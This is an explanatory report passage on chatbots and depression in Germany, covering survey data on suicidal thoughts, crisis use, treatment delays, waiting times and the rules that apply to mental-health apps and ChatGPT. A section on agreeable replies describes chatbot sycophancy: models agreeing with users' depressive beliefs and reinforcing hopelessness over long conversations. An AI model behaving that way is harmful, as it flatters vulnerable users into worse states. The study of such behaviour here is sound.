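Another possibility is that people turn to a chatbot when they are already in a crisis. Some of the best German evidence for this comes from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) questioned 812 new patients at a psychotherapy outpatient clinic at Essen University Hospital between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 245 who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, 197 answered a question about crises, and 121 of those (61%) had used a chatbot in a personal crisis. The share was also 61% among users with depression. If everyone who skipped the question had never used a chatbot in a crisis,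 the share among all 245 would be 49%.

The researchers let patients decide what counted as a crisis, so the answers may include panic attacks and serious arguments. But some patients wrote that they had turned to a chatbot when they were suicidal, to have someone to talk to. In a German study of minors, DAK-Gesundheit (2026) similarly reports that almost 8% use AI to counter loneliness, compared with more than 30% of adolescents with depressive symptoms.

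Chatbot use during a crisis explains the preprint's wording well, because someone who was suicidal before a conversation may easily still be suicidal after it. It explains an increase in suicidal thoughts less well, because people who seek help at their lowest point should have fewer such thoughts later, through regression to the mean. Crisis use would be consistent with an increase only if many of these people opened the chatbot while their crisis was still getting worse.

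Suicidal thoughts are also common in depression, with or without a crisis that the person would describe as one. Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe (2025) points out that suicides almost always occur against the background of a mental illness that has not received the best treatment, most often depression. A simple calculation shows how the illness alone could produce a high figure. Suppose that someone has suicidal thoughts on three evenings in a 30-day month and talks to a chatbot on ten afternoons, with no connection between the two. The chance that at least one of those evenings follows a conversation is

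1 − C(27, 10) / C(30, 10) ≈ 0.72.

If seven in ten people in the depression-chat group had a month like this, half the group could truthfully report suicidal thoughts after a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published how many of the 185 were depressed at the time. Some had presumably recovered, but people who had discussed their depression within the past month were probably more likely to be ill than the rest of the diagnosed group. As with crisis use, this explanation fits the preprint's wording but not the claim of an increase.

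Talking to a chatbot may also have made people notice thoughts that they would otherwise have pushed aside or forgotten. A good reply could have this effect as easily as a bad one. If a user mentions a frightening thought in passing and the chatbot asks whether they are safe, the user is more likely to remember the thought when answering a survey. More people would then report suicidal thoughts without anyone having become more suicidal. Noticing these thoughts could even benefit people if it led them to seek help.

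Finally, some respondents may have agreed with the survey's statements regardless of what they said. Most respondents agreed with each of the eight published statements about experiences with the chatbot, whether favourable or not. Agreement ranged from 92% for "understanding" down to 53% for thoughts of self-harm or suicide. If a fifth of the group, 37 people, agreed with everything, then 61 of the other 148 (41%) had such thoughts, and 41% would be a better estimate for the whole group than 53%.

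Yes-saying cannot explain all the answers, though. Of the eight statements, the one about self-harm and suicide had the lowest agreement, so many respondents distinguished between them. The foundation also asked people to compare AI with psychotherapy, a question nobody can answer by just agreeing, and the answers were spread across all the options.

The illness itself and the use of chatbots during bad phases are the most likely reasons for most of the 53%, though people who agreed too readily probably inflated the figure somewhat. This judgement depends on the preprint's wording. If the question asked about an increase, about half the group noticed a deterioration, and these harmless explanations are much less convincing.

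### Data that would settle it

The foundation could narrow the possibilities without a new survey by publishing the question and showing how many of the 98 also felt oppressed, felt stronger or agreed with every statement. It could then ask the other 352 members of the diagnosed group, who had not discussed their depression with a chatbot in the past month, whether they had had suicidal thoughts in that time. Similar shares in the two groups would suggest that the illness explains the result. A higher share among chatbot users would not show whether they had been more ill to begin with.

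Researchers could send participants short questions on their phones several times a day and compare their thoughts before and after chatbot conversations. This would show whether a crisis began before or after a conversation. Participants would also rely less on memory, although frequent questions might themselves make people notice their thoughts.

Only random assignment can properly separate the effect of the chatbot from the reasons people use it, and such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 20% of people with depression had suicidal thoughts during the trial without a chatbot and 25% had them with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, more than twice the size of the whole Kai trial. They would also need a plan for helping anyone at acute risk, and that help could change the outcome they wanted to measure.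 Trials that use the PHQ-9 already collect some relevant data, since its last question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, and researchers could pool the answers.

### How chatbots reply to people at risk

Researchers know much more about what chatbots write than about how the replies affect users. The usual method is a vignette study, in which researchers send a chatbot invented messages from a person in distress and experts judge the replies. Of the 29 studies of mental health support in the review by Diel and colleagues, 18 used this method or a similar benchmark.

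Chatbots typically gave adequate safety information when a message was about suicide, but in several studies they overestimated or underestimated the seriousness of a case compared with professionals. Other replies were inconsistent, incomplete or potentially harmful. A comparison of 14 widely used chatbots found large differences in quality, and health professionals who assessed replies saw a particular potential for harm in crises. One publication argues that false information may be a greater danger for people who don't write in English, because the models were trained on less text in other languages.

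In one test in German, described in *Ein „Therapiegespräch“ mit KI*, the psychotherapist Alexandra Rausch played a frustrated teacher in the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.2. Near the end, she mentioned a suicidal thought indirectly while thanking the chatbot for its help. ChatGPT recognised it, asked whether she was safe and urged her to tell someone close to her. It also gave her the number of TelefonSeelsorge, a free and anonymous German crisis line open day and night (0800 111 0 111), and told her to call 112 if she felt in acute danger. It then would not move on to other subjects and insisted that she get help.

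This was one conversation with an invented person, and OpenAI has since replaced the model, but it contradicts DocCheck's sweeping claim that AI fails miserably at assessing suicide risk. DocCheck had better support for a narrower criticism, citing an American study in which chatbots tended to break off sensitive conversations abruptly or refer users to outside help in general terms, without properly assessing the risk or drawing up an emergency plan. That could feel like a rejection to a person who has finally confided in someone, even though the advice to seek help is right.

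Vignette studies cannot show how often such failures occur in ordinary use or how they affect people. Real users may write less clearly than researchers, and they may ignore a bad reply. Only two of the 29 studies examined conversations between patients and chatbots. The one survey in this part of the review suggested that harmful content rarely affects the mental health of regular users. That is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about the minority in a crisis.

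The models also change faster than researchers can study them. Diel and colleagues note that OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT in October 2025 to stop harmful conversations from escalating, but that early independent analyses still found risks in the new version.

### Studies that follow users over time

The most useful study of whether distress or chatbot dependence comes first surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. According to Diel and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The wish to escape from problems partly explained the connection. This supports the view that people who are already struggling turn to chatbots. However, it was the only study of its kind among the 36 publications on dependence, and it did not examine suicidal thoughts as an outcome.

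In a randomised trial with 981 participants, those who chose to use a chatbot more tended to have worse psychological and social outcomes. But because participants decided how much to use it, the random assignment doesn't show whether that use caused the worse outcomes. Those who were having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more.

Distress and chatbot use could also influence each other. The review includes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found a two-way relationship between chatbot use and loneliness. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot, spend less time with others and become lonelier. If so, either distress or chatbot use could come first, and a study would need to measure people more than twice to follow the cycle.

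### OpenAI's figures on users at risk

OpenAI has data on far more conversations than any university does. According to Diel and colleagues, the company estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. OpenAI used its own software to identify these signs, and no outsiders have checked the results.

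The 0.15% and 53% figures measure different things. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% covers all users, including those who only want help with a spreadsheet, whereas the 53% covers people with a history of depression who had recently talked about it. The software can also detect only what people write, so it would miss someone who has suicidal thoughts an hour after closing ChatGPT.

Neither figure shows that chatbots put people at risk, because ChatGPT has so many users that it would receive messages from many suicidal people even if it had no influence on them. It would be more informative to know whether signs of risk grow or fade during a conversation, and whether they return in the next one. OpenAI could study this with the data it already has, provided it protected users' privacy and let independent researchers check the method.

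For now, the estimate mainly shows how a failure rate that looks excellent in a vignette study can still affect many users. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of a million people in severe distress, that would be 10,000 people.

### Agreeable replies and long conversations

Chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a behavior that researchers call sycophancy. It arises because developers train the models to give replies that people like, and people often like agreement. Nine of the 32 theoretical publications in the review by Diel and colleagues list sycophancy as a risk for mental health.

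An overly agreeable chatbot can be dangerous for people with depression because it may agree with beliefs the illness causes, such as that they are worthless, that nobody would miss them or that nothing will ever improve. A friend would probably object, and a therapist would ask what supports the belief and what contradicts it. The chatbot might instead reply that these feelings make complete sense after everything the user has been through. It has only the user's own account to go on, but the user may take its reply as an outside opinion that confirms the belief.

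The user's next message is then likely to be a little more hopeless, and the chatbot adapts to that too. One of the publications describes this as beliefs reinforcing each other. The conversation can become dangerous without any single shocking reply, and a safeguard that reacts only to explicit statements about suicide might activate late.

Long conversations give this process more time. Rausch points out that a therapy session lasts 50 minutes and has a structure, whereas a chat can last five minutes or 15 hours. A therapist can use the last part of a session to steer the patient back to everyday life. A chatbot cannot predict when the conversation will end, and the questions at the end of its replies encourage the user to continue. If memory is switched on, it can draw on earlier conversations, which may make the relationship feel closer. For someone who cannot sleep, hours of talking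 about despair may prolong the brooding and take the place of rest or a call to a friend.

Long conversations cannot explain all the thoughts of self-harm or suicide reported in the survey. Only about 54 members of the depression-chat group talked to AI about their illness in longer dialogues. Even if all of them had thoughts of self-harm or suicide, at least 44 of the 98 people with such thoughts did not have such conversations. Agreeable replies could still have contributed in shorter exchanges.

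There is little evidence that the mechanism harms people. Several lawsuits accuse chatbots of having reinforced suicidal thoughts, but accusations cannot establish how common such harm is or what caused it. Rausch describes GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, as extremely validating and therefore popular for "AI therapy", and she links its problems to the stronger safeguards that followed. In her own test, GPT-5.2 sounded sympathetic but firmly discouraged the teacher from giving up her secure job on impulse. So developers can reduce chatbots' tendency to agree, at least in part.

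Users have less control over a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. Rausch used instructions from the internet to tell ChatGPT to avoid excessive validation and ask for evidence against strong claims. The replies became formulaic, and she concluded that even a chatbot with suitable instructions is more likely to agree with users than to question them. One patient in Essen had likewise complained that the chatbot "likes to validate whatever I said before".

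### When chatbots help in a crisis

Of the 121 patients at the Essen clinic who had used a chatbot in a crisis, 39 found it helpful and 82 did not. Among those with depression, 28% (26 of 93) found it helpful, compared with 38% of those with an anxiety disorder. Diel and colleagues gave chatbot users only two possible answers, "helpful" and "not helpful", so the 82 may include both patients who felt worse and patients who noticed no difference.

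The clinic's result differs sharply from the foundation's 85%, but both can be right, because the foundation asked about conversations in general and the clinic asked about the hardest moments. People whom a chatbot had helped through a crisis may also have been less likely to seek professional help at the clinic, which would make chatbots look worse than they are. But people who were too ill to seek treatment are missing too, which could make chatbots look better than they are.

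Of the 100 patients who described their experiences in written comments, 17 mentioned using chatbots in high-risk situations such as acute distress or suicidal thoughts. Some found that chatbots helped in acute situations. Others used them to calm down during panic or to stop brooding, and seven said a chatbot had guided them towards support services. These comments don't prove that a chatbot has prevented a suicide, because nobody knows what the patients would have done without one.

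Chatbot replies may be too long and hard to follow for people in a crisis. Patients who had found a chatbot unhelpful in a crisis gave its answers an average of 54 out of 100 for being understandable, compared with 71 among users who had never tried one in a crisis. Rausch found ChatGPT's replies so long, and so full of lists and questions, that she had to shorten them for publication. Depression impairs concentration, and someone in acute distress may need a short, clear reply with a phone number more than a page of sympathetic advice.

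## Whether chatbots keep people from professional care

In the depression-chat group, 62% thought AI had made a visit to a doctor or psychotherapist unnecessary. Some of them may have missed care they needed, but others may have skipped a visit without harm, and most of the group had been in psychotherapy before. People with depression in Germany already put off seeking help for many months before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots did not create this delay, though they could make it worse.

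### What "unnecessary" can mean

Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe wrote that AI had made "den Gang zum Arzt oder Psychotherapeuten" unnecessary. EAAD translated this as "a visit", but the German phrase can mean either one appointment or seeing a doctor or psychotherapist at all. If respondents saw the same German wording, they may have interpreted it in very different ways.

A man whose depression has come back might talk to ChatGPT every evening instead of seeing his doctor, and so miss treatment. A woman already in therapy might ask the chatbot how to get through a bad weekend and decide not to request an extra session. A student might feel low for a few days after failing an exam, talk it over with the chatbot and recover. All three could truthfully say that AI had made a visit unnecessary, but only the man's case is what Malek Bajbouj calls pseudo-treatment. The doctors whom dpa cited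 in The Star saw a problem if the depression was severe.

The 62% had all seen a professional before, because everyone in their group reported a professional diagnosis. At most, they skipped the first visit of a new episode. Someone who has never been diagnosed and decides after a few chats that they don't need to be would be among the other 1,963 respondents. The foundation has not published whether those respondents thought a visit unnecessary, although a chatbot could do the most damage among them by keeping an illness from being recognised at all.

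Some people may also have agreed with every statement. If a fifth of the group did so, as in the earlier example about suicidal thoughts, the share of the others who thought a visit was unnecessary would still be about half (78 of 148, or 53%).

### The overlap with earlier therapy

Czaplicki and colleagues count 143 people with experience of psychotherapy among the 185. They do not report the 62%, and the press release gives no head count for it, so it is an assumption that both figures have the same base. If they do, about 115 people thought a visit unnecessary, and the smallest possible overlap is

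115 + 143 − 185 = 73 people, or 39% of the group.

At least 39% had therefore been in psychotherapy and still gave this answer. The share could be as high as 62% if all 115 had been in therapy.

The same calculation limits how many people may have missed out on psychotherapy altogether. Only 42 members of the group had never had any, so even if all of them thought a visit unnecessary, they would make up 23% of the group and 8% of everyone with a diagnosis. The foundation's figure mostly describes people who know what therapy is like and how to get it.

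That could be reassuring, because a former patient who gets through a bad week with what they learned in therapy may not need an appointment. But depression often returns, and people who have recovered once may recognise the signs and still put off going back, some perhaps because they remember how long it took to find a therapist.

### How people get treatment in Germany

Treatment usually begins with a family doctor or a psychotherapist. According to psychenet (2025), a German mental health information service, the professional asks about symptoms and earlier illnesses, and the patient needs a physical examination to rule out other causes. In Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe's *Studie* (2022), a yearly survey, 51% of people with depression had turned first to their family doctor, 25% to a specialist and 19% to a psychotherapist.

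Family doctors are relatively easy to see. GKV-Spitzenverband's *Jeder dritte Versicherte unzufrieden mit Wartezeit auf Facharzttermin* (2026) reports that only 14% of surveyed people with statutory health insurance were unhappy with the wait for a family doctor, compared with a third for specialists. This matters for the 62%, because the statement covered doctors as well as psychotherapists. A lack of appointments is probably not why someone talks to ChatGPT instead of a family doctor.

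Psychotherapy takes longer because patients go through several stages. vdek's *Wartezeiten in der ambulanten Psychotherapie* (2026), an analysis by an association of statutory health insurers, describes them:

- In a first consultation (*Sprechstunde*), a psychotherapist clarifies whether the person needs treatment and recommends what to do. An appointment service must find everyone a consultation within four weeks.
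- At least two trial sessions follow, in which patient and therapist get to know each other, confirm the diagnosis and prepare an application to the insurer.
- The insurer has up to three weeks to approve the therapy, or five if an outside expert reviews the application.
- People who need help quickly can have acute treatment instead, with up to 24 sessions of 25 minutes and no application. If the appointment service arranges it, the wait must not exceed two weeks.

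### How long the wait is

The psychiatric society DGPPN notes in its *Basisdaten Psychische Erkrankungen* (2026) that nobody in Germany systematically records waiting times for psychotherapy. Surveys of therapists suggest an average of four to six months before treatment starts. Patients recalled shorter waits in a survey reported by DocCheck, where 96% said they had waited less than three months between the first conversation and regular therapy, and 85% considered their waiting times reasonable.

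Billing data do not settle the dispute, because the organisations that analyse them measure different periods. The insurers measure two waits, one from the last consultation to the first trial session and the other from the last trial session to the start of therapy. The association of doctors and psychotherapists who treat patients with statutory insurance in Bavaria (KVB) measures the whole period from the first consultation. Its *Steigende Wartezeiten in der Psychotherapie* (2026) reports a median of 108 days in 2025, up from 93 in 2019.

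The federal chamber of psychotherapists (BPtK) told the Bundestag that patients wait about 20 weeks on average, and longer in rural areas. It had already used that figure in *Weiterentwicklung der psychotherapeutischen Versorgung* (2023) for the time between first consultation and treatment, so the number may be several years old. The shortest reported wait, from Zi, a research institute for outpatient care, covers only appointments that patients get through the appointment service (telephone 116117).

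| Part of the wait | Source | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy appointment through 116117 | Zi | Published February 2026 | 6 days on average |
| Search for a first conversation with a psychotherapist | Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe | Patients' memories, September 2022 | 10 weeks on average |
| Last consultation to first trial session, adults | vdek | 2024 | Median 14 days, mean 23 |
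| Last trial session to therapy, adults | vdek | 2024 | Median 18 days, mean 27 |
| Last consultation to acute treatment, adults | vdek | 2024 | Median 21 days, mean 42 |
| First consultation to approved therapy, Bavaria | KVB | 2025 | Median 108 days |
| First consultation to treatment | BPtK | Not stated | About 20 weeks on average |

When the insurers published an earlier edition of their analysis, the chamber's president, Andrea Benecke, accused them of "salami tactics" for looking at only two parts of the wait, according to BPtK (2023). The insurers answer that patients in trial sessions are already seeing a therapist and so are not waiting. The Bavarian figure overstates how long people go without any professional contact, and the insurers' figures understate how long they wait for therapy to begin. Both sides also have money at stake, since psychotherapists want higher fees and insurers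 have to pay them.

Acute treatment is the weakest part of the system. Over 61% of adults wait more than two weeks, the limit for appointments made through the service, and 28% wait more than six. Yet DGPPN reports that the service made 99% of its offers on time in 2024. Presumably many patients look for acute treatment without the service or turn down its offer. In vdek's *Psychotherapeutische Versorgung verbessern und Ressourcen effektiver einsetzen* (2026), the insurers acknowledge that severely depressed people in particular sometimes report long waits.

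Waits for psychotherapy may soon get longer. On 10 July 2026, parliament passed the savings law that psychotherapists had campaigned against. The law caps the budget for outpatient psychotherapy, and BPtK (2026) expects it to make care noticeably scarcer.

Billing data also miss patients who drop out before starting therapy. If a patient has a first consultation, finds ChatGPT good enough in the following weeks and never starts therapy, none of the waits in the table get longer.

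### People who go without treatment

Most of the delay comes before people make an appointment. In the 2022 barometer, people with depression had taken an average of 20 months to seek help. A third had sought it immediately, while the 65% who waited did so for an average of 30 months. The foundation carried out that survey in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hegerl attributed the delay to the hopelessness and lack of drive typical of depression, stigma and the shortage of care.

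Twenty months is about four times as long as even the chamber's 20-week wait. A chatbot that persuaded people to see a doctor a little sooner could therefore save more time than one that only supported them while they were on a waiting list. But a chatbot that made seeing a doctor seem less urgent could do correspondingly more harm.

Many people with a mental illness do not get suitable treatment. DGPPN estimates that only 18.9% of adults with a mental illness contact a professional about it in a given year, and that 26% of people with severe depression receive treatment in line with the guidelines. The 18.9% comes from data collected between 2008 and 2011 and is probably too low now. BPtK's *Psychotherapeut\*innen sind das Rückgrat der Versorgung* (2026) reports that yearly treatment cases (a patient counts once for each quarter in which they are treated) rose from 4.6 million in 2013 to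 7.4 million in 2023. Among respondents who were ill at the time of the 2022 barometer, 62% were taking medication, 48% were in psychotherapy and 35% had both, leaving about a quarter with neither.

About 600,000 people have a first consultation with a psychotherapist each quarter, and some 40% of them, or 240,000, receive no further outpatient psychotherapy. The chamber does not say how many of these gave up looking for a place. Others will have learned that they were not ill or that they needed a different kind of help, an assessment ChatGPT cannot reliably make.

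In the foundation's barometer of September 2026, one in three people with depression said they wanted to use self-help to get through the wait for a treatment place, according to idw. The figure covers all kinds of self-help, including sport and relaxation, so it does not mean that a third use chatbots for this purpose. Another motive, given by 58%, was to contribute to their own recovery. Neither motive suggests that people have given up on treatment. The 46% of the depression-chat group who hoped to get the illness under control by themselves are more of a concern, though some of them may also have been in treatment.

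### Visits before and after people started using AI

A US survey asked more directly about visits to professionals. In October 2025, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues questioned 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel (*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, *JMIR Mental Health*, 2026). The invitation did not mention AI, which made AI enthusiasts less likely to sign up. In a typical week, 638 respondents used AI for their mental health, and 511 of them had seen a mental health professional at some point. These 511 compared how often they saw professionals now with how often they did before they began using AI.

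| AI users who had ever seen a professional | People | Fewer visits | The same | More visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Currently seeing a professional | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety | 242 | 26.0% | 57.4% | 16.5% |
| Milder or no symptoms | 269 | 30.5% | 57.2% | 12.3% |
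| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | 120 | 30.0% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| No suicidal thoughts | 391 | 27.9% | 58.3% | 13.8% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Twice as many people reported fewer visits as reported more, but AI may not be the reason, since therapy normally ends. Someone who started using ChatGPT in the winter and finished therapy the following spring would answer "less" even if the chatbot had no influence. Of the 145 people with fewer visits, 118 were no longer seeing a professional. The result for current patients has the opposite flaw, because it includes people who see a professional more often only because they recently began therapy.

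People who were more ill had not cut back on professional care noticeably more than others. The differences by symptoms and by suicidal thoughts are small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but 36 people with suicidal thoughts reported seeing professionals less often, which could have serious consequences for them.

Heavy users were the exception, as half of them had reduced their visits. They used AI for their mental health every day, or for long periods on several days a week. After adjusting for age, income and other traits, Ueda and colleagues found that the odds of being a heavy user were 2.4 times as high for people with suicidal thoughts (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.0). The heavy users who cut back on visits may have replaced their therapist with a chatbot, or they may have lost their therapist and then turned to a chatbot. The survey cannot show which happened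 more often because it included only 83 heavy users and questioned them only once.

Among respondents under 40, the age limit in the foundation's survey, 27% reported fewer visits. The gap between this and the German 62% is mostly due to differences in the questions. A person can consider one visit unnecessary without seeing professionals less often overall. Americans may also have more reason to switch to a free chatbot, since German statutory insurers pay for psychotherapy. As in the German data, people who had never seen a professional are missing. Nobody asked the 127 such people among the American AI users whether they would have sought help without AI.

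### Whether chatbots lead people to care

Chatbots can also point people towards treatment, and 40% of the depression-chat group had used one to learn about treatment. A few patients at the Essen clinic said a chatbot had guided them towards support services, but the clinic could not question people who had stayed away because of a chatbot.

Many people use chatbots alongside therapy. In a therapy platform's survey of its own patients, 52.4% said they used AI for their mental health, according to heise online's *AI in psychotherapy*. Some used it to prepare for sessions or sort their thoughts. This can make therapy more productive, and it fits the American result that current patients more often reported an increase in visits than a decrease.

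ChatGPT does not seem to refer people with at least moderate depression symptoms to professionals more often than it refers others. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, found this by analysing 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms did talk to ChatGPT more about their mental health, loneliness and relationships, especially late at night.

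One likely reason is that depression is hard to recognise from text. Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict from people's language who had moderate or worse symptoms. Given one person with such symptoms and one without, their method would pick the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A chatbot that responds only to clear signs of illness will miss many people who need a doctor. It could ask directly about symptoms, but then it might send many healthy people to practices that are already full.

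### Filling a gap or delaying treatment

The two readings of the 62% apply to different people. A woman who talks to ChatGPT in January while waiting for therapy that starts in March is filling a gap. So is someone who talks to it at two in the morning because they cannot sleep and every practice is closed. Sehgal and colleagues found late-night use, which suggests this is common. Neither person loses treatment by talking to a chatbot, provided they keep their appointments.

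Delay is the greater danger for people who have not yet asked anyone for help, or whose depression has returned. They have no appointment, and even the slight relief found in the trials could keep them from making one while they are still ill. The published figures suggest that gap-filling is more common than delay, since most of the depression-chat group had been in therapy before and most American users had not changed how often they saw professionals. Thousands of people could still be putting off treatment they need.

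A randomised trial with people who are not yet in treatment could show how often that happens. German researchers have already recruited such a group for a nationwide trial of automated feedback after online screening. According to PsyPost, a team led by Matthias Klee of Heidelberg University Hospital used data from 871 adults in that trial to examine whether their beliefs about depression predicted who went on to treatment. The adults had at least moderate symptoms of depression and had received no diagnosis or treatment in the past year.

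A chatbot trial could start the same way. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive a leaflet about depression, a chatbot that only offers support, or the same chatbot with an offer to help them book a consultation through 116117. They could not stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT. With participants' consent, researchers could use insurers' billing data to see who saw a professional and when, instead of relying on memory. They would also need to measure symptoms for about a year.

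The trial would need to measure depression and time to treatment as well as visits, because fewer visits can be a good or a bad sign. If people with the supportive chatbot started treatment later than the leaflet group and were at least as depressed, the chatbot would have delayed care they needed. If they started treatment just as soon and felt better in the meantime, it would have helped them while they waited. If fewer of them saw a doctor but more had recovered, some of the visits they skipped would have been unnecessary.

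The trial would have to be large. If 30% of the leaflet group began treatment within six months, a trial of 871 people split evenly between two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about eight percentage points. Detecting a fall of five points would take about 1,250 people in each group.

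## Which rules apply to chatbots used for mental health

A company that wants German health insurers to pay for its depression app has to show that the app benefits patients. OpenAI does not have to show this for ChatGPT, even when someone has much the same conversation with it as with the app. EU data protection law and the EU's AI Act apply to OpenAI, but neither requires evidence that talking to ChatGPT helps.

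### Why the maker's stated purpose decides

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate a disease. The maker sets this purpose through the label, instructions and advertising. How people use the software does not change its classification, so millions of people telling ChatGPT about their depression does not make it a medical device.

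This rule makes sense because people with depression also keep diaries and look up their symptoms on Google, and it would be absurd to demand clinical trials from everyone who makes a notebook or a search engine. The drawback is that companies benefit from making no medical claims. A start-up that tests its chatbot on depressed patients and advertises the result has to pay for approval, while a company that makes no such claims avoids that cost and may reach far more patients.

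A disclaimer offers limited protection because advertising also helps determine whether the regulation applies. If a company promoted its chatbot as a way to overcome depression, the regulation would probably still apply despite a sentence in the terms of use about seeing a doctor.

New products are making it harder to tell which chatbots count as medical devices. According to lecture slides from Universität Hamburg, Prof. Valmed, which is used by doctors and psychotherapists, became the first large language model approved as a medical device in Europe in April 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which is for patients. A product with that name comes closer to having a medical purpose than ChatGPT itself, though explaining a test result to someone is not treating them.

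### How an app becomes prescribable

The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps doctors can prescribe as a DiGA. The procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer obtains the CE mark, which declares that the app meets EU rules for medical devices. Only devices in risk classes I, IIa and IIb qualify, according to the official description published by Bremen, so the riskiest class is excluded.
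2. The manufacturer puts together its application. FIM-Portal's *DiGa-Verzeichnis im Fast-Track-Verfahren Registrierung* lists the documents, which include a certificate for information security under the ISO 27001 standard, proof that testers tried to break into the system and that the company fixed the weaknesses they found, and studies of the app's benefit.
3. BfArM assesses the application within three months, or up to six in justified cases. The authority checks the manufacturer's statements on matters from data protection to ease of use, and examines the evidence of a "positive healthcare effect", as BfArM explains.
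4. BfArM lists the app permanently, lists it provisionally or rejects it. If the evidence is incomplete, a manufacturer with a suitable plan for a study can get a provisional listing of up to 12 months, according to BIOPRO's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung (DiGAV)* (2026).
5. Once the app is on the list, doctors can prescribe it and statutory insurers pay. Reforms that took effect in 2026 require manufacturers to monitor results in everyday use and tie part of the price to performance, according to the legal website Global Law Experts.

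According to BVMed (2026), the association of German medical technology companies, a positive healthcare effect can be a medical benefit, such as a shorter illness or a better quality of life. It can also be an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as knowing more about their illness or sticking to their treatment, so it does not have to include a reduction in depression. For class IIb devices, only a medical benefit counts.

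Insurers may also pay for an app before anyone has proved that it works, as GKV-Spitzenverband's *DiGA-Bericht gemäß § 33a Absatz 6 SGB V* (2026) points out. During the provisional year, nobody has yet shown that the DiGA relieves depression in the patients who use it, and the same is true of ChatGPT. The DiGA, however, loses its place on the list if the study fails.

In early 2026, BfArM's list contained 78 apps, according to the Hamburg slides. Thirty of them were for psychotherapy, and only two of those used AI. One likely reason so few did is that a study becomes outdated when the manufacturer replaces the language model.

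The requirement of a medical purpose also excludes some apps that doctors use. According to BVMed (2024), an app that only lets patients chat with a doctor or hold a video consultation cannot become a DiGA, because its main function is communication.

### What may happen to a message about depression

Suppose a 24-year-old woman tells ChatGPT that her depression has come back. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this is health data, which companies may process only with her explicit consent or under one of a few other exceptions. Typing the message is not explicit consent, because she has not agreed to any particular use of it. The GDPR also has no general exception for information people volunteer in a private conversation.

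OpenAI stores users' messages with their accounts, and if memory is switched on, ChatGPT can refer to them weeks later. It may also use conversations to train its models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI's software looks for signs of severe distress in what users write.

It is less clear whether an employee could read the message. According to AINews, OpenAI said in 2025 that it wanted to give conversations protection similar to the confidentiality of talks with a doctor or lawyer, and to restrict even its own employees' access. The company can change that aim, whereas a German psychotherapist who reveals what a patient said can face criminal charges.

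Companies could also use chatbot conversations for advertising. OpenAI decided in January 2026 to introduce advertisements in ChatGPT. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, argues that this gives the company the same incentives that degraded social media, in a technology whose risks are much harder for users and regulators to detect. Advertisers would presumably pay well to reach people who cannot sleep or have just separated from a partner. A company would need the woman's explicit consent to choose advertisements based on her depression. If she had entered the same sentence in a DiGA, the manufacturer could not have used it for advertising even with her consent.

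vzbv's *Urteil* reports that, in a similar case, the Cologne Regional Court upheld a consumer organisation's suit over the chatbot in Snapchat, which had unlawfully used minors' data for advertising.

The woman can ask OpenAI for a copy of her data, demand that the company delete it, and complain to a data protection authority. These rights mainly help her after she has shared her data. BfArM checks a DiGA's data protection before patients can get the app on prescription, but no authority has to approve ChatGPT's data protection before she starts using it.

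### The parts of the AI Act that apply

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, and its parts take effect at different times. Four of them matter for chatbots and mental health.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Relevance to conversations about depression |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 | Covers all chatbots, but only in serious cases |
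| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Documentation; makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| Duty to make clear that users are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Covers all chatbots unless it is obvious |
| Strict duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 in the original Act; in November 2025 the Commission proposed August 2028 | Covers many purpose-built chatbots, but not ChatGPT |

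The August 2026 date also appears in a guide to AI-generated content by Wettbewerbszentrale (2026), a German association against unfair competition. The duty to identify AI will change little for people who discuss their depression with ChatGPT, because they already know it is an AI.

The ban on manipulation could matter more. It covers systems that distort people's behaviour, either through deliberately manipulative techniques or by exploiting their age, disability or social situation, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Long-lasting depression may count as a disability, but a single short episode may not. A lawyer would still have to show that the chatbot distorted the person's behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely. That is difficult while researchers do not know whether chatbots make anyone's depression worse.

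*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for the Act to recognise psychological damage from dependence and manipulation even without physical harm. The Act's preamble already mentions harm to psychological health, so this change would clarify the law more than extend it. BEUC also wants stricter duties for the more immersive AI companions.

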